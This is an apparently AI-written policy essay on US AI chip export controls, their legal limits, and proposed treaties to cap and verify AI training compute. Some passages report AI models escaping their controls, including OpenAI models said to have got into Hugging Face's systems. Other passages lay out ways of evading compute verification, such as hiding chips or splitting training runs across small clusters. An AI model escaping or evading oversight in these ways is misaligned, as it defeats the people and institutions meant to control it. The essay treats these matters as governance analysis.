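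Two members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, had also signed the letter questioning the June order. He argues in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) that models are becoming better able to break free of their controls as they become more capable. Wanting the government to have a kill switch is consistent with objecting to its improvising one from export law.

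### What an American company does at home

The OpenAI incident points to ECRA's main limit. The law lets the president control exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, as well as certain activities of Americans. An American company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing, so it needs no license from BIS, however large or dangerous the model is.

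Many people who worry about AI catastrophe expect the most dangerous models to come from the leading developers, and the strongest public models today are American. Export controls can slow the spread of chips and model weights to other countries, but they apply to a dangerous American model only after it has been built.

The authority over Americans' activities might be slightly broader. The U.S. Code requires Americans, wherever they are, to get a license for activities that "may support" the development or production of chemical or biological weapons, even if the items involved aren't otherwise controlled. BIS can notify a person that a particular activity needs a license, and it must deny the license if the activity would materially contribute to such a weapon.

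BIS regulations define "support" very broadly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the term covers any contract or service that a person knows may assist the forbidden use. BIS could therefore try telling a developer that it needs a license to offer a model that gives detailed help with biological weapons. This would be a new and aggressive use of a provision meant for people who help specific weapons programs. It would also apply only to weapons, so it wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous because nobody could control it.

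BIS also can't easily stop a developer from posting its model's weights online, because published software is generally outside the EAR. In 2024 members of both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act to change this. It would have given the Commerce Department express authority over AI systems and removed legal obstacles to controlling open models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US lawmakers unveil bill for easier AI model export controls* (2024). Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the government had the tools to control hardware but lacked "those same clear tools" for AI systems, according to WTTL.

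### Comment, courts and free speech

BIS can issue rules without taking public comment first, and it has used this freedom on a large scale. The Diffusion Framework took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS accepted comments until May 15, the day companies were due to start complying with most of it. This speed would help a regulator respond to a dangerous new capability, but the next administration can drop a rule just as fast.

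People who object to a BIS decision have few ways to challenge it. ECRA exempts the agency's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally sue federal agencies. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security. Challengers can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress authorized.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, made the second argument in court. It sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed that the order exceeded both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which governs most US economic sanctions. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later,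 so there was little left for the court to vacate.

IEEPA bars the government from restricting "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay says that this limit applies to sanctions but not to export controls. That seems to be a mistake, because ECRA doesn't let officials control items that IEEPA protects in this way. A developer could argue that a model's answers, or even its weights, are informational materials, but nobody could plausibly argue that a chip like the H100 is.

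Controls on models also raise free-speech questions under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also regard restrictions on releasing open models or accessing models over the internet as prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints but don't forbid all of them.

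Chip controls mostly avoid this free-speech problem. A license requirement for hardware applies before a model exists, and it doesn't depend on what anyone wants to say with the hardware. A government that wanted a safety rule likely to survive in court would have good reason to start with chips. The rule would be less precise, because the chips that can train a dangerous model can also train a harmless one.

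### Who could change what

Some changes need only BIS, while others need the president or Congress.

| Change | Who could make it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consider a buyer's safety practices in chip licensing | BIS | ECRA doesn't name accidents as a purpose |
| Require licenses for large chip purchases in friendly countries | BIS | Conflicts with the duty to protect US leadership |
| Put the weights of advanced models back on the control list | BIS | Misses published weights and remote use |
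| Make preventing AI accidents an aim of foreign policy | President | The next president can reverse it |
| Use emergency or defense production powers on AI companies | President | Untested, and open to legal challenge |
| Treat remote access as an export | Congress | Doesn't cover Americans at home |
| License training inside the United States | Congress | Needs a new law and a capable regulator |

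BIS could probably attach more conditions to chip licenses than it has so far. ECRA allows such conditions, and the January 2026 policy on China already makes exporters certify how buyers will screen users and who may receive a model's weights. BIS could similarly ask a foreign buyer to test its models for weapons-related abilities. Its legal case would be strongest if it tied the condition to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

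The agency might even gain some influence over American developers this way. BIS could require a company to follow safety practices throughout its operations before exporting large numbers of chips, much as the Framework's broadest permission depended on where a company kept its computing power. A company that kept all its chips in the United States could ignore this requirement, and others might argue that it had too little to do with the export.

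Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could control models through 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items it hasn't yet classified. BIS would publish the technical features that concern it, so every developer would know whether its model was covered. This would address much of the complaint about private letters. It wouldn't settle whether remote use is an export, a question BIS avoided in its November rule by requiring licenses for chips instead of rentals.

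The president has some powers outside export law. Under the Defense Production Act, Biden required developers to report on the training of powerful models and the results of safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a president could in theory also use the act to allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet licensing requirements, though it calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. When the institute wrote, the act was due to expire in September 2025, so this route also depends on Congress renewing it.

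IEEPA is another possible legal basis, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia under it already cover some cloud services. But sanctions under IEEPA require a foreign threat, and the law's protection for informational materials applies to them directly. They are better suited to cutting off a hostile user than to slowing a careless developer in California.

Only Congress can clearly authorize the government to license AI training inside the United States. The Institute for Law & AI considered whether existing powers could support a full system for licensing AI hardware, training and release, and its short answer was no. Mark and Scher also think the authority must come from Congress, and they cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. That law gives a federal agency power over domestic civilian nuclear activity, while ECRA gives no agency similar power over domestic computing.

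Congress is already considering a smaller step, the defense bill's provision on remote access to AI chips. Congress could also add loss of control over AI to the purposes listed in ECRA and explain how officials should weigh that risk against American leadership. The amendment would take a few sentences, and BIS would no longer have to present an accident risk as a foreign military threat.

Some in the industry support a broader law. On the day it shut down its models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar a few days earlier, with outside assessments of models and protection against political favoritism. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*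 (2026) warns that the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue more private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

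## Proposals to turn chip controls into limits on dangerous AI

Even with a clear legal basis for safety controls, policymakers would still have to decide what the controls should require. Today's rules depend mostly on who is buying a chip and where it is going. Several researchers have designed systems that would depend instead on what people build with the chip. The last column below combines features of the stricter designs.

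| | US controls today | A regime for a safety purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces restrictions | Buyers in China and certain other countries | Anyone able to train a dangerous model, including American companies |
| What triggers them | The chip's performance, its destination, the buyer and the use | The size of a chip cluster or training run, or a country's failure to meet safety standards |
| Use inside the United States | Almost unrestricted | The same limits as abroad |
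| Chips already sold | Mostly left alone until someone moves, resells or rents them out | Owners register them and put large clusters under monitoring |
| Who verifies | BIS and the exporters | International inspectors, plus the intelligence services of the major powers |
| What ends the restriction | A change in US policy, sometimes as part of a trade deal | Good evidence that developers can build more capable AI safely |

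### The Secure Chips Agreement

The design closest to existing export controls is the "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that didn't meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. The agreement borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts members from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that don't comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards.

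Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part. Belfield points out that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The agreement would also not affect most of the chip trade, since these chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips.

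Suppose the United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants to join. It now gets its chips by negotiating with Washington, and Belfield expects it might resent new conditions. To qualify, it would pass a law requiring companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government beforehand, assess the risks, protect the model's weights from theft and allow independent tests before release. Large data centers would report how they used their chips. Once the UAE met the agency's standards, members could sell it advanced chips in large numbers.

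Every chip would have a unique ID, and sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a registry. Inspectors would visit the largest data centers, pick racks at random and check whether anyone had tampered with the chips' monitoring features. Belfield expects these visits to come late because governments dislike them. The IAEA agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded.

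If inspectors discovered that an Emirati company had secretly trained a powerful model, and the government refused to act, the other members would stop selling chips to the UAE. They would reconsider if it came back into compliance.

Losing access to new chips would punish the country, but by then the company would already have its model. The Emirati company G42's reported share of the 2025 chip deal was about 100,000 chips a year. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s and ran at half their peak 8-bit speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days.

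Belfield answers that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date quickly. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chip on sale three years later would be more than four times as fast. A government that hoped to compete in AI for decades would therefore take the threat of losing access to new chips seriously. The threat would do much less to deter a government that expected a single model to be decisive, and it can't deter an accident.

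The agreement is also more permissive than one might expect from its nuclear model. Members would have to forbid training runs they judged too risky, but Belfield sets no fixed cap, and he wants the agency to promote advanced AI as well as police it. He thinks the agreement would more likely begin with US allies than with China. But China could earn access to chips by meeting the standards, an option the present controls don't offer.

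### A treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping most development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and they don't expect developers to learn how to control it before they build it.

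The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that could later admit other countries. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, make sure it was in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body, and submit a register of its chips. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

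Members would track new chips from the factory to the data center. They would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. Any transfer of chipmaking tools, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval, because a country could join, build up its chip industry and then leave.

The treaty would set three limits on training, measured in total operations. To see how the limits fit the 16-chip rule, take the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored and run it at half its peak 8-bit speed, as Scher and colleagues do:

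16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 15,800 trillion operations per second

| Total operations | What the treaty would require | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Above this, US and Chinese inspectors must approve the training run | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 | Upper limit for further training of models that predate the treaty | 73 days |
| 10^24 | Upper limit for training a new model | 2 years |

The last limit is a hundredth of Belfield's 10^26 threshold. It is also below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek used to train V3, so developers would have to train new models with much less computation than they had used for some existing ones. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

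A single small cluster would need two years to reach the limit, which makes cheating with one impractical. But ten such clusters could together reach it in 73 days if they split the work efficiently. The treaty would forbid this, and slow connections between the clusters would reduce their speed, but inspectors would have to find ten sites that each looked legitimate.

Existing models leave a bigger gap. Without declaring any chips, someone could take a published model and reach the limit of 10^23 operations on further training in ten weeks. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations as of mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, which no treaty could recall.

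### Who would punish a violation

Members could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If a country kept breaking the rules, others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on data centers.

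These provisions would work best against a small country. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every council member, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centers. Each would still have its own intelligence services and could act alone on credible evidence, but acting against a nuclear power over its use of a data center would risk war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, argues that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect rival powers to sabotage its project, and relies on that threat to deter such bids. Its proposed chip controls are aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, much as they do with the material for nuclear weapons. The United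 States and China could agree to these controls without giving up their own most advanced models. That makes an agreement easier to imagine, but it leaves deterrence as the only protection against the danger from those models.

### Safety conditions in Congress

American lawmakers have also proposed tying chip exports to safety. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed certain laws. It would also require the Commerce Department to block all exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws.

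This resembles Belfield's bargain, since countries would get chips in return for regulating AI. It applies to Norway and China alike, and it has no performance threshold, so chip designers couldn't avoid it by making slightly weaker chips. But the required laws go far beyond safety. They would require governments to review AI products before release, share AI's economic gains, protect electricity customers and ensure union jobs at data centers. A country with excellent safety rules might not qualify if its unions were weak. The bill also doesn't provide for inspections abroad or deal with chips already there.

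In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a broader bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

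Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions export controls as a tool of US policy, but the bill's main restrictions fall on developers. They would apply to American companies at home, which ECRA can't do. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee advanced models, certain chips and rented computing.

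### Counting chips

All these plans except the bills depend on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and seven on-site inspectors, but only three include export controls on AI chips. The designers evidently see export controls as one possible part of a larger system.

A registry is technically simple. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Whoever last took responsibility for a chip would be accountable if it disappeared. Random audits would probably expose a large diversion, because a company needs thousands of chips for a leading model and would have to hide all of them.

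Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that governments could also begin verifying agreements immediately if they let foreign inspectors count chips and install cameras. Most of the more technical tools need years of work, but physical access can often take their place. However, a government that would accept a remote check may refuse to let rivals walk through its data centers.

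Location verification could reduce the number of visits, but it can't show what a chip is doing.

### Checking what chips are doing

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. Ansari rates such records "currently deployable", the highest of four grades, above "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative".

Software can also classify computing jobs by their use of power, memory and network connections. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari also rates this method as deployable where the operator cooperates, but as "near-term" for use against people who disguise their work, because nobody has systematically tested it against them.

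Even a classifier that is 95% accurate can produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs break the rules, and the classifier mislabels about 5% of violations and 5% of legitimate jobs. It would flag 9 or 10 violations and about 50 legitimate jobs. Inspectors could look into those 60 or so alarms, but probably not the roughly 60,000 that a million jobs would produce at the same rates.

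Another method is to ask operators to declare everything their chips have done, and then rerun a sample of it. If 1% of the declarations are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false declaration. The verifier needs to see code and data that the operator may consider secret, so the rerun would have to happen in a data center that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult to achieve.

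Inspectors also have to account for nearly all of a large data center's time. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Training a model with 10^24 operations would take about 281,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of that total. Inspectors would need to account for more than 96% of the month's chip-hours to rule out such a run, and about 99.7% of a year's chip-hours to rule out one spread over the year. A higher cap would be much easier to verify, because the same data center would need almost four months of uninterrupted work to reach 10^26 operations.

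Scher and Thiergart think limiting connections may be more promising. Inspectors could arrange chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still run a model that answers questions, because text takes up little data, but training a model across groups would be very slow. One full set of updates for a model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about 19 minutes, and training requires many thousands of updates.

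Developers are learning to exchange less data, which will weaken this method. It also works better for high caps than low ones. A single group of 128 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in three months without using the slow links, but it would need 25 years to reach 10^26.

### Chips that need permission to run

An expiring license would build the limit into the chip. A secure circuit would allow a set amount of computing, then block further work until the owner entered a new license signed with the regulator's key. If the UAE broke the Secure Chips Agreement, its existing chips would stop working when their licenses ran out, so members wouldn't have to wait years for the chips to become outdated.

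One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip, each with its own copy of the lock. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a separate processor inside a sealed case, where it monitors all the data entering and leaving the AI chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were made for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

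Ansari puts on-chip counting of operations in the "requires R&D" category and lists enforcement built into hardware among the least mature tools. Development would take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would need another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers began now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a guard processor to existing chips, and think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

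A working lock would still restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones, because it counts operations and can't detect their purpose. To interrupt the UAE's 12-day training run early, a regulator might license each chip for 10^20 operations at a time. An H100 would use that up in about 28 hours whether it was training a dangerous model or serving a hospital, so every honest operator would need a new license almost daily.

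Whoever issued the licenses would also have a lot of power over other countries' economies. Governments that lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 would have reason to worry about Washington controlling them. Belfield suggests requiring several parties to approve a large training run. Scher and colleagues mention giving the United States and China switches to each other's clusters, but leave this out of their draft.

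### Chips nobody has counted

A registry of new chips would not cover those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new production and control known data centers even under a low training cap. As the cap is lowered, they think finding hidden chips would become unworkable first. The treaty would require members to find clusters less than one six-hundredth the size of those that satellites can reliably detect.

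If a search missed 1% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, about 200,000 would remain. Connected in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in under six days, even if they were no faster than H100s. Scher and colleagues therefore reject the argument that old chips will soon be a negligible share of the total, since the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, regardless of how many are monitored.

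The search for unrecorded chips gets easier over time, because chips wear out and owners replace them. It would be easiest if governments started keeping records years before they needed a treaty. A registry would also be useful for today's export controls, so a government could support one without deciding whether it wanted limits on AI.

China's own production is a harder problem for Belfield's plan, which relies on refusing to sell chips. Epoch AI forecasts that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 alone will be more than enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. The superintelligence treaty would put inspectors in China's chip factories, which would require China's consent, so the treaty gives China a joint leadership role.

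### Cheaper training

A fixed cap allows more capable AI as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the two-year training run on 16 H100s would take eight months after one year of progress, 81 days after two years and 27 days after three. A breakthrough could cause a much more sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

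The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Its technical body could lower the caps quickly, subject to a veto by either council member. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes an expert panel that would keep revising the cap, tightening it whenever a model reached the same ability with less computing.

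Revising the cap regularly avoids restricting research, but it makes the chips harder to find each year. If the cap fell to a third, inspectors would have to find clusters of about five H100s instead of 16. After a few more years, they would be looking for ordinary computers. Restricting research would avoid this problem, but governments would have to police what scientists study and publish, which would raise serious free-speech questions in the United States. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they are probably right that a training cap can't last for decades without it.

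### Models that already exist

The treaty's limits apply to training, on the assumption that running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of the time could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that a later agreement would need more intrusive controls on running models.

That warning already applies to the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which had finished their training. A cap on new training would have left them intact, and developers could have kept running thousands of copies.

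Inspectors would need to know what a model was being asked to do, which is far more sensitive information than the number of chips its owner has. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but nobody knows how well such monitoring would work against a government. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely watched data center so that every copy runs under supervision, but this can't work for weights that are already public.

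The rule on small clusters would also let some large models run unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with 750 billion parameters, like the one Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on, takes up 750 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. It would fit on an unmonitored cluster with room to spare, whereas a 3-trillion-parameter model wouldn't.

### Why the United States would bind itself

The United States has the most to give up because it has most of the world's AI computing power and the best models, and a cap of 10^24 operations would take away much of the benefit of both. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would end the American lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

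They argue that these burdens are worth accepting because superintelligence built anywhere could kill Americans too, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is far too high. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will find the burdens absurd, so the case for the proposal depends more on the estimate of the danger than on any detail of the verification system.

Stopping alone isn't very attractive to those who do think the danger is serious. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries do too, and say that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing.

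Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative that wouldn't require a treaty. If strict export controls and excellent security kept every other country well behind the United States, the US government could limit dangerous AI by regulating its own companies. The lead would have to be long enough for safety work to matter, and a few months probably wouldn't be. Congress would also have to be willing to pass the regulations.

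A promise by the United States would also be hard to enforce. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory cut off an American company that ignored the standards, but Belfield notes that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defense. The superintelligence treaty would let any member leave with 12 months' notice if it first gave up or disabled its large chip clusters. A president who wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to meet that condition.

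## Whether controls born of rivalry help or harm safety

No government has adopted a chip regime designed for safety, so the existing controls affect the risk of an AI catastrophe only as a side effect of competition with China. Some people who worry about that risk support the controls because they think the controls reduce it. Others think rivalry is a large part of the danger and that the controls make it worse.

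### A lead to spend on caution

The most common safety argument for the controls is that they give American developers time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer in which to build powerful AI more carefully. An American company could spend six months testing a model and stay ahead if its nearest Chinese competitor were two years behind, but it would lose its lead if the competitor were only two months behind.

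This assumes that the lead is long enough and that whoever has it would use it to proceed more cautiously. Chinese models trail by only about seven months, although the gap in computing power is much larger.

There is little evidence that anyone has used a lead this way, and most of it concerns model releases. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a few partners for defensive work, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as the classic example of using time this way, but that release was in 2019, three years before the chip rule.

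In all these cases, a developer delayed wider access to a finished model. No leading American developer is publicly known to have paused training because its Chinese competitors were far enough behind. The government hasn't required such a pause, even in the Diffusion Framework. Amodei has said he would favor slowing down if other countries did too, which suggests he doesn't think the present lead is large enough for the United States to slow down alone.

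Even a delayed release helps only if defenders put the time to use. Commey studies withheld models, not chips, but a lead raises the same problem. Suppose selected defenders get a model early. They benefit only if they deploy their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the model, or one like it, becomes public. With the random waiting times Commey assumes, the chance of this is:

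Chance = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × w))

Here d and a are the yearly rates at which defenders deploy and adversaries find a substitute, and w is the length of the head start in years. Commey's baseline for a is 0.95, which means adversaries take about a year on average. If defenders take six months on average and the head start lasts seven months, they have a 56% chance of being ready in time. Extending the head start to a year raises that chance to 64%. Halving the defenders' average time while keeping the seven-month head start raises it to 76%, so in this example faster deployment helps more than a longer head start.

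### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how careful the leader of an AI race can be and still win. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

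Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its own safety until the two payoffs are equal:

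*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = Δ ÷ *e*

If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety. A lead of 0.5 is half the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

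In the model, halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead. A policy that increases both reduces the danger only if the lead grows by a larger proportion. For example, if chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and the enmity from 0.4 to 0.7, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 57%. If enmity were already at its maximum of 1, a longer lead would always reduce the danger.

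The lead in this formula is the lead over the second team, which today is probably another American company. Controls on China don't change that gap. They could still matter if American companies mind losing to each other less than Chinese companies mind losing to them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest this refinement but don't work it out. By the same reasoning, an American runner-up that is 0.1 behind, with an enmity of 0.2, lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.5, while a Chinese team that is 0.3 behind, with an enmity of 1, allows only 0.3. Holding the Chinese team back would make the leader safer, but only until that team was 0.5 behind, because the American competitor would then set the limit.

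The result also depends on what the teams want and know. In the model, a team gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it always turns spare lead into safety. A real company might turn it into revenue or an even longer lead. The teams also know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, whereas a developer that wrongly believes its AI system is safe has no reason to slow down. Finally, the first team to finish in the model wins everything, which may not be true of AI.

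### Fewer developers and suppliers

Another argument for the controls is that they limit the number of developers at the frontier. BIS made a version of this argument when it introduced the Diffusion Framework. The race model offers some support, since if enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 92% with five teams and 83% with two. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

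The best reply is that cost already excludes almost everyone from developing the most advanced AI. Belfield thinks rules for such AI need to cover only five to ten large companies. He projected in 2024 that the largest training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100 chips and five gigawatts of power. The companies that can afford to compete include Alibaba and ByteDance, and the controls have slowed Chinese developers but not forced them out.

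The controls might also preserve the concentrated supply chain that any later safety agreement would need. Belfield's plan builds on the controls. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely the supply chain's bottlenecks are to loosen. But they reject racing ahead while slowing opponents, because they think nobody, including the winner, knows how to make superintelligence safe.

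The controls also preserve the reward that Belfield's plan relies on, since a government can't offer chips as a reward if it already sells them to everyone. But the reward works only if the other side wants the chips and Washington is willing to trade them for safety commitments. So far Beijing has limited its companies' purchases, and Washington has linked chip sales to rare-earth magnets.

### How the controls could add to the danger

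Jensen Huang argues that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, and US Treasury officials gave the same warning in 2021. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that US restrictions appear to have spurred China to replace foreign technology. Huang and the officials were thinking about markets and American leverage, but the point matters for safety too. If China could make enough good chips without foreign tools, other countries could no longer use their control of the supply chain to limit its AI development.

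The argument holds only if China would otherwise have stayed dependent. Jin and colleagues also report that China made technological self-reliance a national priority in its 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, three years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Restrictions on chipmaking tools should delay China's independence, while restrictions on finished chips alone would give Chinese factories more customers without hindering their production.

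The controls may also encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. Jin and colleagues see open models as insurance, because companies can run and adapt them without relying on a foreign supplier. They compare this with Huawei, which developed an open operating system after losing access to parts of Google's Android. Z.AI and Moonshot have become more open, and at a 2026 conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for more open-source development.

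Nobody can recall published weights, and other developers can keep improving them. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the original model in each size class they studied. But the study doesn't show that the controls caused the shift. Open release can also help defenders who couldn't otherwise get a strong model. Commey compared four ways of releasing a model and found that each could be best under some assumptions.

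Export controls may also encourage secrecy. Chinese centers have largely stopped submitting their fastest machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and Jack Dongarra, one of its organizers, has linked this to US sanctions. A company with smuggled chips has even more reason to hide its data center, and inspectors under a later agreement would then have more trouble finding it.

Secrecy can lower the risk in the race model, though. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% when neither team knows either team's capability, and 83% when both teams know both. A leader that doesn't know it has a close rival is less tempted to cut corners on safety. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

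*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how rivalry becomes an argument against safety rules at home. In May 2025 the House voted to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, though the measure didn't become law. Supporters said that without it the country would lose the race to China. That March, OpenAI had warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

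Abiri says this reasoning makes sense only if a lead lasts, if safety rules slow developers down and if moving faster makes a country more secure. He disputes all three. His main evidence against the first is that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but percentages like these can make a gap look smaller than it is. The third assumption looks weakest, because a country doesn't become safer by being the first to build an AI it can't control.

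Supporters of the controls can reply that Abiri is criticizing deregulation, not chip controls. Amodei wants both strict controls and safety laws, and a country far ahead in chips can adopt such laws with less risk of falling behind. The two policies are consistent, but members of Congress who have just voted for chip controls to keep China from winning may be reluctant to vote for slowing American companies down.

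### Two precedents from the Cold War

The controls might also create so much distrust that China would refuse any later agreement on safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new US curbs on AI chips among the threats to the current easing of tensions between the two countries.

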